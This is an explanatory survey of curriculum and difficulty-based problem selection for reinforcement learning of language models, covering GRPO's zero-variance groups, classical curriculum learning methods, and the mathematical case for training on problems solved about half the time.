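# Choosing training problems by difficulty in reinforcement learning of language models: from classical curriculum learning to online difficulty filtering

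## Why does the choice of problems matter when language models learn by reinforcement?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical score (the reward), and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. In one common form, the model attempts mathematics or programming problems and a program checks its answers. Some of those problems teach the model nothing, because it always solves them or never does. Curriculum methods try to focus training on the rest. They take a fixed collection of problems, called the pool, and order, filter or weight them by difficulty.

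The vocabulary of reinforcement learning comes from older work on agents that act in an environment. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the terms apply to language models. The policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions, is the language model itself. An action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The reward is usually a single number given only at the end of a complete answer (a rollout), even when the answer runs to thousands of tokens.

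For many tasks, that number comes from a second model, which developers train to imitate human preferences. In mathematics and code, a simpler automatic check can replace this second model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open methods for this late stage of training, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this approach. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI used such checks to train a model on maths and programming problems. The model had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a set format, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the reference answer. For programming problems, the developers ran the model's code against test cases. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of about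 5.3 million rollouts.

### One problem through a training step

The algorithm in that run was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and most of the literature on choosing problems assumes it. Suppose the problem asks for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 13. The policy writes eight rollouts, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. Two of them reach the correct answer, 9. The other six contain mistakes, such as reducing the exponent modulo 13 instead of 12, which leads to 8. The checker gives the correct rollouts a reward of 1 and the wrong ones a reward of 0.

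The pass rate, p, is the probability that the policy solves a given problem. Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of p, here 2/8, or 25%.

GRPO next asks how each rollout did compared with the others in its group. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give the formula for this quantity, the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

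The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A correct rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (Some implementations divide by seven instead of eight inside the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

Every token in a rollout is assigned that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of each token in the two correct rollouts and lowers the probability of each token in the six wrong ones, with a limit on how much one update can change each probability. Because correct rollouts are rarer here, each gets three times the weight of a wrong one, and the two groups have equal total weight (2 × 1.73 ≈ 6 × 0.58). The method is crude at the level of single steps, because if a wrong rollout contains nine good lines and one bad one, the update discourages the good lines too.

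If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are correct, because every reward then equals the mean of 1. (The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so the formula gives 0/0, which implementations set to zero.) A group with identical rewards is called a zero-variance group. The policy has written eight full answers for such a group, but the rewards don't change its parameters. Many versions of GRPO also penalize the policy for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. That penalty can still change the parameters, but it carries no information about how to solve the problem.

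Scoring failure more harshly would not give the group a learning signal. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives wrong answers −1 instead of 0, but the advantages are the same after the subtraction and division. *DAPO* also points out that, besides wasting computation, having many zero-variance groups in a batch makes it effectively smaller, so the average update is weaker and noisier.

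### How common the waste is

Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, measured how many problems give GRPO nothing to learn from, while testing a method that learns during training which difficulty levels to draw from. The problems came from DeepScaleR, a public collection of about 40,000 competition-style maths problems. After Koyluoglu removed duplicates and set test problems aside, 37,970 remained for training. Before this training, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, tried each of them eight times. It failed every time on 34.3% of the problems and succeeded every time on 17.1%, so just over half would have given GRPO nothing to learn from in those tries.

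"Never solved" here means not solved in eight tries. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try will fail all eight about two times in three, so some of the 34.3% are hard but solvable.

Koyluoglu trained with uniform sampling, the usual baseline, which draws problems at random from the whole pool. The share of zero-variance groups fell from 62% with four rollouts per problem to 48% with eight, 37% with sixteen and 31% with thirty-two.

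The share of problems that produce identical rewards depends on how well the problems suit the model. *EP-GRPO* (2026) notes that identical rewards are especially common early in training and on very hard tasks, when every answer tends to be wrong, and again once a model gets everything right. A weaker model can produce identical rewards on more of the same problems. On the DeepScaleR pool, Koyluoglu found that the smaller Qwen3-0.6B got eight identical results on 62% of the problems, and all of the increase came from problems it never solved. On a pool of programming problems, the 1.7B model got identical results on 68%.

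The waste comes mainly from right-or-wrong scoring. In another task from the same paper, an agent writes financial research reports, and a language-model judge scores each one by the share of a rubric's criteria it meets. Only 1.1% of the groups had zero variance, because two reports almost never earn exactly the same partial credit.

The share of problems with mixed results usually seems to fall as the model improves. In the DAPO experiments, the share of always-solved problems kept climbing through the run. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that the share with mixed results dropped sharply partway through GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and attributes this to the model having already learned many of the problems drawn. Koyluoglu's runs are the exception, with the share staying near one half for 1,000 steps. Repetition probably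 explains the difference. Those runs drew eight problems per step, at most 8,000 from a pool of 37,970, so nearly every problem was new to the policy. DAPO draws 512 problems per step from a pool of about 17,000 and gets through the whole pool roughly every 33 steps.

### Why more rollouts help so slowly

Sampling more rollouts per problem gives a rare success or failure more chances to appear, but it is an inefficient way to reduce zero-variance groups. In Koyluoglu's figures, going from four rollouts to thirty-two multiplies the generation for each problem by eight and only halves the share of these groups.

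The arithmetic behind this is short. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, then all G rollouts are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a zero-variance group is the sum, p^G + (1 − p)^G. It depends heavily on p:

| Pass rate | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
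| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 0% or 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Eight rollouts are usually enough to get both successes and failures on a problem of medium difficulty. But if the policy solves a problem only once in a hundred tries, even thirty-two rollouts will all fail almost three-quarters of the time. In a pool like DeepScaleR, pass rates cluster near 0 and 1, with few in between, so most zero-variance groups come from problems on which extra rollouts rarely help.

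Koyluoglu checked that this accounts for the measurements by fitting a U-shaped Beta distribution to the pass rates of a larger model, Qwen3-4B, on the same pool. The fitted curve predicts zero-variance shares of 65%, 52%, 42% and 34% for the four group sizes, three to five percentage points above those measured while training the 1.7B model. Its parameters, 0.32 and 0.30, also explain the pace of the decline. The all-wrong share shrinks roughly in proportion to G^−0.32 and the all-correct share to G^−0.30, so each doubling of the rollouts removes about a fifth of the zero-variance groups. At 256 rollouts per problem, the curve still predicts a zero-variance share of 18%.

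Under a fixed budget, giving each problem more tries means using fewer problems. With 128 rollouts per step, a developer can give four tries to each of 32 problems or 32 tries to each of four. Based on the measured shares, the first arrangement yields about twelve groups with mixed rewards and the second fewer than three, though the larger groups give steadier estimates. If possible, it is better to draw different problems than to add tries.

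### What a method can change, and when it decides

Training problems can be ordered, filtered or weighted. Ordering keeps the whole pool and sets the sequence, classically from easy to hard. Filtering removes problems, either permanently or temporarily. Weighting keeps every problem available but draws some more often than others. A closely related method changes how many rollouts each problem receives; *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) lists it under "allocate".

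Some systems write new problems instead of choosing from an existing pool. *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (2026) describes systems such as R-Zero and Absolute Zero, in which a proposer invents problems and the solver's pass rate determines which ones count as useful. Such a system can in principle produce problems of whatever difficulty the model needs next, but it must also have a way to check solutions without supplied answers. Absolute Zero gets its answers by running programs. Methods that order, filter or weight an existing pool already have reference answers or tests, but they are limited to the problems in that pool. Koyluoglu notes that no sampling method can create a gradient on a problem whose pass rate is zero; it can only move the rollouts to other problems.

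Almost all of these methods look for problems that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and many prefer those it solves about half the time. They differ more in when they choose problems, and fall into four groups on that basis. The timing matters because the pass rate changes as the policy learns, and because measuring it directly requires generating rollouts, which is the computation these methods are meant to save. Koyluoglu sorts earlier work by this timing, and *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) uses a similar division.

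A developer can score every problem once before training, often by letting the untrained model try it several times, and then fix a schedule or delete the easiest and hardest problems. POLARIS, a published recipe, removes the problems that the model solves in all eight attempts. Scoring takes many rollouts (303,760 for eight tries at each DeepScaleR problem), but every later run on the same pool can reuse the scores. The scores become outdated as the model improves. POLARIS filters again at the end of each training stage, but the pool does not change between those points.

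Another option is to choose problems by group during training. The developer sorts the pool into bins by difficulty, and the training run keeps estimating how informative each bin is and draws more problems from the more informative ones. It usually does this with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks among a few options and learns from the results which to pick more often. Each result updates the estimate for a whole bin, so the estimates can keep up with the policy even when it rarely sees the same problem twice. The drawbacks are that these methods treat all problems in a bin as alike, and most of them still sort the problems before training.

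Choosing problems after generating rollouts removes the need to estimate their difficulty in advance. DAPO generates rollouts first, discards the groups with zero reward variance, and samples more problems until the batch is full. The selection is up to date because it uses the current policy's results on each problem, but generating the discarded rollouts still takes compute.

The remaining option is to predict, before generating rollouts, whether each problem will be useful. GRESO, for example, is more likely to skip a problem the longer its recent run of zero-variance groups. Such records also go out of date. In the experiments of *Train at Moving Edge*, GRESO increasingly let through problems that had looked useful in the log but no longer were. The paper's method, HIVE, therefore also measures how uncertain the current policy is as it processes the problem text. This took 0.82 seconds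 per training iteration, compared with 147 seconds for generating the rollouts.

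## What was curriculum learning before language models?

Curriculum learning began as the idea that a neural network, like a school pupil, should learn from easy examples before hard ones. At first, a person chose the order. Later methods chose it using measurements of the network itself, and in reinforcement learning, methods shifted from favoring easy tasks to favoring tasks of intermediate difficulty.

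In 1993, Jeffrey Elman reported that a network could learn a simple grammar if it started with limited capacity and gained more as it learned. Animal trainers had long used a similar method, called shaping. Rohde and Plaut challenged Elman's conclusions in 1999, leaving it unclear whether starting small helps machines learn. The question was still open in 2009, when *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues) gave the idea its present name and a formal definition.

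### Easy examples first

In their best-known experiment, a network with three hidden layers had to sort small greyscale images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. An easier set contained only the regular cases: squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network trained first on the easy set and then on the full one, for at most 256 passes in total. Over 20 random starts, test error was lowest when the switch came after 128 passes, the latest switch they tried.

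The curriculum network had also seen twice as many different images, which could have explained the gain. To check, Bengio and colleagues trained another network on both sets mixed together from the start. This mixed-set network did significantly worse than the best curriculum, and about as well as a network that switched sets after 16 passes.

In the second experiment, an early language model learned to rank the possible next words in five-word windows of Wikipedia text. Its first pass used only windows in which every word was among the 5,000 most common, which left 270 million of the 631 million windows. Each later pass added 5,000 words, up to 20,000. A comparison network used all 20,000 from the beginning. The curriculum network overtook it after about a billion updates and finished with an average log rank of 2.78 for the correct word, compared with 2.83 for the other network. The gain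 was small but statistically significant. If these are natural logarithms, the typical rank improved from about 17 to 16.

Why should the order matter if the network sees the hard examples in the end? Training moves a network's parameters downhill on an error surface with many valleys, and the network can settle in a poor one. Continuation methods, a family of optimization techniques, start from a smoothed surface with fewer valleys and restore the detail gradually. Bengio and colleagues proposed that a curriculum does the same. They gave each example z a weight W between 0 and 1, which depends on a stage λ that runs from 0 to 1. The training distribution at each stage is then

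Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) · P(z)

where P is the distribution the network must eventually handle. The sequence counts as a curriculum if no example's weight ever falls and the entropy of Q, a measure of its diversity, keeps rising. At λ = 1 every weight is 1 and Q equals P. Each stage has its own training objective, and the last one is the real objective. Under this definition easy examples never leave the training set, whereas many filters for language models remove problems once the model has mastered them.

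The experiments fit the smoothing hypothesis, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that hard examples are often noisy and training on them early wastes time. In a toy test with a linear classifier, training only on examples that fell on the correct side of the ideal boundary gave 16.3% error, compared with 17.1% for unfiltered examples.

A curriculum of this kind combines a difficulty score, which ranks the examples, with a pacing rule, which sets how far down the ranking the learner may go at each point in training. In 2009 the researchers chose both by hand and acknowledged that their pace was "fixed arbitrarily". They suggested that a learner might do better by concentrating on examples that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

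### Letting the learner decide what is easy

Few datasets divide as neatly as squares and rectangles. In 2010, Kumar, Packer and Koller, in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, pointed out that ranking examples by hand is laborious and that what looks easy to a person may not be easy for the algorithm. Their method uses the model's own loss, the measure of its error on an example, as the difficulty score. Each round solves

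minimize r(w) + Σ vᵢ fᵢ(w) − (1/K) Σ vᵢ

Here w stands for the model's parameters, r is a penalty on complicated models, fᵢ is the loss on example i, and vᵢ is 1 if the round includes that example and 0 otherwise. Including an example adds its loss to the total and subtracts 1/K, so the total is lowest when the round includes exactly those examples whose loss is below 1/K. The algorithm alternates between choosing examples for the current parameters and fitting the parameters to the chosen examples. It then divides K by 1.3, which raises the threshold by 30%, and repeats until every example is included.

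One of their tests was to predict whether DNA sequences bind to a given protein. For four of the five proteins, the method changed the test error by at most 0.6 percentage points. For the fifth, where ordinary training often got stuck in a bad solution, the error fell from 35.4% to 30.8%. We would expect this pattern if the method helps by avoiding bad solutions. The method took about 50% longer to run than ordinary training.

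Self-paced learning excludes examples that are too hard, but never those that the model has already mastered. An example with almost no loss always passes the threshold, even though the model can learn little from it. *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* later argued that the method is prone to overfitting because it cannot use prior knowledge about the examples, and proposed a framework that combines such knowledge with self-paced learning.

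### Choosing tasks by learning progress

A difficulty score measures how hard a task is, but it is more useful to a trainer to know how much the network is learning from the task. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) measured this directly in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*. They also doubted that tasks can always be ranked by difficulty. In one of their tests, a network reads a random sequence and must write it out a given number of times. The sequence length and the number of repeats each range from 1 to 13, giving 169 tasks, and it isn't obvious whether copying a long sequence once is harder than copying a short one ten times.

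"Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks" treats each task as one option of a bandit. At every step, the bandit algorithm chooses a task and the network trains on a batch from it. The reward is the learning progress on that batch, divided by the time it took to process and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Rewards change during training because a task stops yielding progress once the network has learned it. The paper therefore uses Exp3.S, a bandit algorithm designed for changing rewards, which chooses at random 5% of the time so that no task disappears.

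The simplest measure of progress is prediction gain, the loss on a batch before the update minus the loss on the same batch afterwards:

prediction gain = L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′)

Here x is the batch, and θ and θ′ are the parameters before and after training on it. Computing the second loss takes an extra evaluation. Using the squared length of the gradient, ‖∇L(x, θ)‖², as the signal instead avoids this. For a small step, the loss on the batch falls by about the step size times this quantity, so a batch that causes a larger update should also give a larger gain.

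Graves and colleagues showed that a large update can be a poor guide to learning. True progress on a task depends on the gradient averaged over all its examples, because pushes in opposite directions cancel out. The average of the squared gradients is larger:

average of ‖gradient‖² = ‖average gradient‖² + variance of the gradient

The first term on the right measures real progress, and the second measures disagreement between examples. Suppose one task is to predict a fair coin, and the network already gives heads a probability of 50%. It has nothing left to learn, but every flip still pushes its log-odds up or down with a gradient of size 0.5, so the signal is 0.25. In another task the answer is always heads, and the network gives it 70%. The gradient has size 0.3 and the signal is only 0.09, so a bandit that maximizes this signal would choose the coin, even though every update on the second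 task is an improvement.

Prediction gain has the same bias, because training on a flip that came up heads improves the prediction of that flip. A variant called self-prediction gain measures the improvement on another example from the same task, which removes the bias but makes the signal noisier.

In the copying test, the network learned somewhat faster with prediction gain and self-prediction gain than with uniform sampling, but did much worse with the squared gradient. It learned nothing when trained only on the hardest task. The best signal was based on how much information the network's weights had absorbed, and with it the network reached the hardest task about twice as fast as with uniform sampling. The network practised short sequences with many repeats first, then long sequences with few, an order that a single easy-to-hard ranking would be unlikely to produce.

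Uniform sampling was still a surprisingly strong baseline. Graves and colleagues suspected that the tasks a network is learning fastest dominate its updates anyway, so that uniform sampling acts as an implicit curriculum and its main drawback is wasted computation. GRPO's zero-variance groups are an extreme case of this waste.

### Returning to forgotten tasks

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, measured progress from scores alone, which also suits reinforcement learning. Whenever the learner (the student) trains on a task, a second algorithm (the teacher) records the change in score since the last time, r, and updates a running average for that task:

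Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q

The constant α, 0.1 in their experiments, sets how quickly old score changes lose weight in Q. The teacher usually picks the task with the largest absolute value of Q and sometimes picks at random. A task whose score drops from 95% to 85% therefore gets the same priority as one whose score rises from 5% to 15%, so the student goes back to tasks it is forgetting. In the simplest version, the teacher can detect a drop only when it picks that task again, which is one reason it needs the random picks.

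They tested several variants on a network that learned to add nine-digit numbers. When the curriculum varied the maximum number of digits, the variants that used absolute values beat the best hand-made schedule. When it varied the length of each number separately, the hand-made schedule was hard to beat and uniform sampling was competitive.

Matiisen and colleagues also trained an agent on five stages of mazes in the video game Minecraft, from a single room to four rooms separated by lava and walls. An agent trained only on the last stage made no progress, and one trained on an even mixture of the stages learned slowly. The teacher roughly matched a carefully tuned manual schedule. However, the results average only three runs and leave out occasional failures in which the agent kept circling backwards in the first room, so they overstate the method's reliability.

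*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes two problems with selecting tasks by learning progress. When a learner scores zero on every task, none of its scores change, so the teacher samples all the tasks equally, including those the learner can't yet begin to learn. Later, when the learner has nearly mastered one task but still scores zero on the next, small changes in the first score lead the teacher to keep returning to the first task.

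### From easy tasks to intermediate ones

In supervised learning, even a very hard example comes with the right answer and so produces a gradient. But an agent rewarded only for success learns little from a task it always fails. This gave researchers in deep reinforcement learning a reason to avoid tasks that were too hard as well as those that were too easy.

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to reach positions in a space. They called a goal one of "intermediate difficulty" if the current policy reached it in 10% to 90% of attempts. The lower limit ensured that the agent received some reward, and the upper limit kept it from practising what it already knew. Any lower limit up to 25% and any upper limit down to 75% gave basically the same result. A second network learned to generate these goals from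 the agent's recent successes and failures, rather than searching for them in a fixed pool.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) instead chooses among existing tasks, which are levels of computer-generated games. The agent continually predicts its future reward, and after each attempt the method scores the level by the average size of the errors in those predictions. If the agent always fails a level, it learns to predict failure, so the errors are small. The errors tend to be largest on levels that the agent has begun to solve but can't yet solve consistently.

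A score describes the agent as it was when it last played the level, so scores go out of date. Jiang and colleagues therefore mixed two distributions:

probability of a level = (1 − ρ) · P_score + ρ · P_staleness

The first favours levels with high scores, and the second favours levels the agent hasn't played for a long time. The weight ρ was 0.1 in the main experiment. Performance improved only when the method used both.

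On Procgen, a set of 16 games, the agent scored 28% higher on unseen levels than with uniform sampling. The paper's headline figure of 76% comes from combining the method with another, UCB-DrAC, which gave 30% by itself. In a separate maze environment with known difficulty levels, the method shifted towards harder mazes as training went on, without access to the difficulty labels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) still used this form of replay five years later.

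Other researchers had the training system design the tasks. An obvious approach is to reward a designer for making the agent fail, but such a designer soon builds mazes with unreachable goals. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, added a second agent, the antagonist, and rewarded the designer for the difference between the two agents' results:

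regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train. The regret is zero if a maze is impossible, because both agents fail, and also if both agents solve it equally well. The designer gains only from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The antagonist therefore helps separate impossible tasks from tasks that are too hard for now. The protagonist's pass rate can't separate them because it is zero in both cases.

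True regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy for each level. That policy is rarely available, so later methods estimated regret from the agent's own predictions of reward. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two such estimates in a simulated robot-navigation environment, using 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. One estimate rose slightly with the success rate and was unrelated to how much the agent could still learn. The other was weakly related to this, but was so noisy that it also favoured levels the agent had already solved. Rutherford and colleagues suspected that the agent predicted reward poorly because it could see only part of its surroundings.

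They replaced the estimates with a quantity they called learnability:

learnability = p(1 − p)

Here p is the agent's success rate on a level, which is its chance of getting a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. Their product, p(1 − p), is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero at 0% or 100%. The formula comes from Tzannetos and colleagues, who proved for two simple settings that choosing the task with the highest p(1 − p) gives the largest expected improvement at each step. The product is also the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, which is the square of the standard deviation in GRPO's advantage formula.

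By default, the method runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains for 50 rounds, with half of each batch from those levels and half from new random ones, before the method tests levels again. It outperformed random levels, prioritized level replay and a related method in four environments. Testing levels took much less time than updating the policy, because fast simulators ran the attempts in parallel. With language models, generating answers often takes longer than the updates.

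### Does the order itself help?

While some researchers were refining these signals, *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) tested whether sorting examples helps at all. It took the term "pacing function" from *On the Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2019), which was more favourable to curricula and argued that an ideal one reshapes the error surface without moving its lowest point.

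The difficulty score in Wu's main experiments measured how reliably networks classify an image they weren't trained on. The experiments combined this score with 180 pacing rules, which differed in how many images were available at the start and how quickly the rest were added. Under each rule, networks trained on the images in three orders: easiest first, hardest first and random. With the random order, the training set grew on the same schedule, so any extra benefit of the easiest-first order had to come from the sorting.

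With three random starts, this gave 540 runs for each order on each of two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues also trained 540 networks in the ordinary way. Many curricula beat the average ordinary network, but the best of 180 attempts will usually look good by luck, so they divided the ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and used the best group as the baseline. No order or pacing rule significantly beat that baseline, and easy-first did no better than random.

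Sorting did help in two situations. Easy-first training beat ordinary training when both lasted only about one or five passes through the data, instead of a hundred. It also won by a wide margin when the researchers gave 20% to 80% of the images wrong labels. At noise levels of 20% and 60%, the best pacing rules excluded every mislabelled image throughout training, so the gain came from filtering out bad data rather than from ordering the good data. Tests on larger collections of food photographs showed the same pattern.

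This is strong evidence against fixed easy-to-hard schedules for long training on clean images. It is weaker evidence about methods that adjust to the learner, because Wu and colleagues computed every score before training. It also doesn't show whether ordering helps in GRPO, where a problem the model always fails gives no gradient from the reward. Runs on language models can also be short. Koyluoglu's, for example, covered less than a quarter of the pool, which is closer to the conditions in which easy-first ordering helped. Finding out whether ordering helps language models requires controlled comparisons on those models.

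### What carried over to language models

Reinforcement learning of language models usually measures difficulty by pass rate, instead of the human labels and model loss used earlier. Methods still use pacing rules, in the form of fixed schedules and repeated filtering. POLARIS, for example, removes solved problems after each stage. Some methods also still use bandits, usually to choose among difficulty bins. The preference for intermediate difficulty comes from deep reinforcement learning; the 2009 curricula and self-paced learning both started with the easiest examples.

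The meaning of the progress signal has changed more. Graves and Matiisen rewarded a measured improvement in loss or score. Methods for language models more often look for mixed rewards, which show that a problem can produce an update but not that the update will improve the model. Mixed rewards are in this respect closer to the squared gradient than to self-prediction gain. They are convenient because a single group of rollouts is enough to identify them, while measuring improvement requires testing the model again after the update.

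Two safeguards also became less common. Bengio's curricula ended with the full training distribution, but a permanent filter never brings back the problems it removes. The teacher also deliberately returned to tasks whose scores were falling. A filter that permanently deletes solved problems can't do this, because training no longer shows whether the model has forgotten how to solve them.

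## Why prefer problems that the model solves about half the time?

Several mathematical arguments favour problems with a pass rate near 50%. They show convincingly that a model learns little from problems it almost always or almost never solves, but they are much weaker evidence that 50% is better than, say, 25%. Most of them calculate how large an update a problem can cause, or an upper limit on how much it can help, and a large update does not always improve the model.

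### How the pass rate affects the size of an update

Zero-variance groups are one reason to avoid problems with pass rates near 0% or 100%. Groups with mixed rewards also differ in how much they change the model.

Leaving aside the limit on how far one step can go, GRPO's update for a problem is

update = average over rollouts of (advantage × ∇log π)

Here ∇log π is the gradient of a rollout's log-probability, which is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that rollout more likely. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, wanted a bandit to favour the groups of problems that cause the largest updates, which they took as a sign of immediate learning. Computing the length of every update would be expensive, so they approximated it:

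length of update ≈ |advantage| × length of ∇log π

They then kept only the absolute advantage and averaged it over the rollouts. With right-or-wrong rewards, this average depends only on the share of correct rollouts in the group. If that share is p, each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and each wrong one has an advantage of −p/√(p(1 − p)). The average size is therefore

p · (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) + (1 − p) · p/√(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

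This equals 1 when half the rollouts are correct and falls to zero when all or none are.

The square root is also the reward spread, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Multiplying the average by the number of rollouts gives the group's total advantage:

total |advantage| = 2G × reward spread

*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this form of the identity. Under it, a group with two correct rollouts out of eight has a spread of 0.433 and a total advantage of 6.9, compared with 8 for a group with four correct. Koyluoglu proves the version for implementations that divide by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation, where the multiplier is 2√(G(G − 1)). The multiplier depends only on G in both versions, so choosing problems by reward spread is the same as choosing them by total advantage.

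These formulas use the pass rate observed in one group. A problem with a true pass rate of 10% will often produce groups with no correct rollouts, which contribute nothing. The last column below averages over all the groups of eight that a problem can produce:

| True pass rate | Chance of a zero-variance group | 2√(p(1 − p)) | Average absolute advantage with 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
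| 25% or 75% | 10% | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

By this measure, a problem with a 50% solve rate is worth about 18 times as much as one at 1%, but only about 1.2 times as much as one at 25%. The curve is nearly flat around its peak, which favors training on a broad middle range of solve rates over aiming for exactly 50%.

### What the shortcut leaves out

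The absolute advantage does not account for the length of ∇log π, which varies between rollouts. A token that the policy was almost certain to write adds very little to this gradient, while a less likely token can add a lot. It also does not account for cancellation between rollouts that push the parameters in opposite directions.

The missing part can be written exactly. Let c be the average of ∇log π over correct rollouts and w the average over wrong ones. Without the division by the standard deviation, correct rollouts have an advantage of 1 − p and make up a share p of the total, while wrong ones have an advantage of −p and make up the remaining 1 − p. The expected update is then

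∇p = p(1 − p) · (c − w)

The left-hand side is the gradient of the pass rate, so on average the update moves in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest. The pass rate determines the factor p(1 − p) but not c − w, the difference between what makes correct answers likely and what makes wrong answers likely. A problem with a 20% pass rate whose correct answers all use the same good idea can produce a larger update than a problem with a 50% pass rate whose correct and wrong answers look alike.

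The difference c − w is also the gradient of the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)). Ranking problems by p(1 − p) therefore assumes that every problem's log-odds are equally easy to move, but there is no general reason to expect this.

In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation replaces the weighting factor p(1 − p) with √(p(1 − p)). Some versions of GRPO skip the division, which makes a group's total advantage 2G × spread². The total still peaks when half the answers are correct, but very easy and very hard problems count for less. A group with 10% correct has 36% of the maximum total instead of 60%. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, the division changes the expected length of a problem's update but not its expected direction. The division can still change the direction of a whole batch's update, because it changes how much each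 problem counts in the sum.

### Noise and the limits of a single step

Update size would be a weak reason to prefer a problem even if we could measure it perfectly, because a developer can double the size of every update by doubling the learning rate. A method that picks high-spread problems may look better partly because it takes bigger steps. Koyluoglu tuned the learning rate separately for each method to guard against this.

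A higher learning rate doesn't make an update any less noisy, however. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, a paper about screening problems with a few rollouts before generating the rest, base their argument on noise. They define the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a problem's update as

SNR = ‖expected update‖² / variance of the update

The expected update is what infinitely many rollouts would give, and the variance measures how far an update from N rollouts typically strays from it. For pass rates below 25% or above 75% and at least three rollouts, they prove that

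SNR < 4N · p(1 − p)

With eight rollouts, the ratio is below 2.9 at a pass rate of 10% and below 0.32 at 1%. The theorem applies to RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

To see why the ratio matters, suppose the training run takes a step of size 1 on a single problem whose pass rate varies smoothly with the parameters. Zhang and colleagues show that the expected gain in pass rate is at least

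½ ‖∇p‖² · (1 − 1/SNR)

If the SNR is below 1, this is negative and guarantees nothing. A smaller step would restore the guarantee, but the model would learn more slowly. In practice, a batch averages over many problems, which reduces the noise further.

The proof counts only the noise that comes from the random number of correct rollouts. Differences between the rollouts add more noise, so the true ratio can be far below the bound. The same calculation gives a ceiling of N(N − 1)/2 at a pass rate of 50%, or 28 with eight rollouts, but a problem at 50% may come nowhere near it. The theorem rules out the extremes without showing that the middle is good. (A version of the paper carries a notice, dated 5 September 2025, that its authors are investigating an unspecified issue. The algebra behind this bound is sound.)

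Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CurES*, reach a similar curve from a different starting point. They ask how much one step can raise a problem's pass rate if the policy may change only slightly, by at most δ in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For small steps, the answer is

largest gain = √(2δ · ∇pᵀF⁻¹∇p) ≤ √(2δ · p(1 − p))

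F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the parameters alters the policy's answers. The inequality follows from the Cramér–Rao bound, which here means that ∇pᵀF⁻¹∇p can't exceed the variance of the reward. If δ is 0.001, for example, one step can add at most 2.2 percentage points to a pass rate of 50%, 1.3 points to 10% and 0.4 points to 1%. The policy reaches this maximum only if its parameters can raise the probability of all correct answers in the same proportion while lowering the probability of wrong ones.

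CurES samples each problem with a probability proportional to exp(√(p(1 − p))/τ), where a larger τ makes the sampling more even. Like the bandit method, it selects problems by reward spread, but it also sets how many rollouts each sampled problem gets, based on an estimate of the variance of that problem's update. This estimate includes the lengths of ∇log π and the difference between correct and wrong answers, which the simple proxy leaves out.

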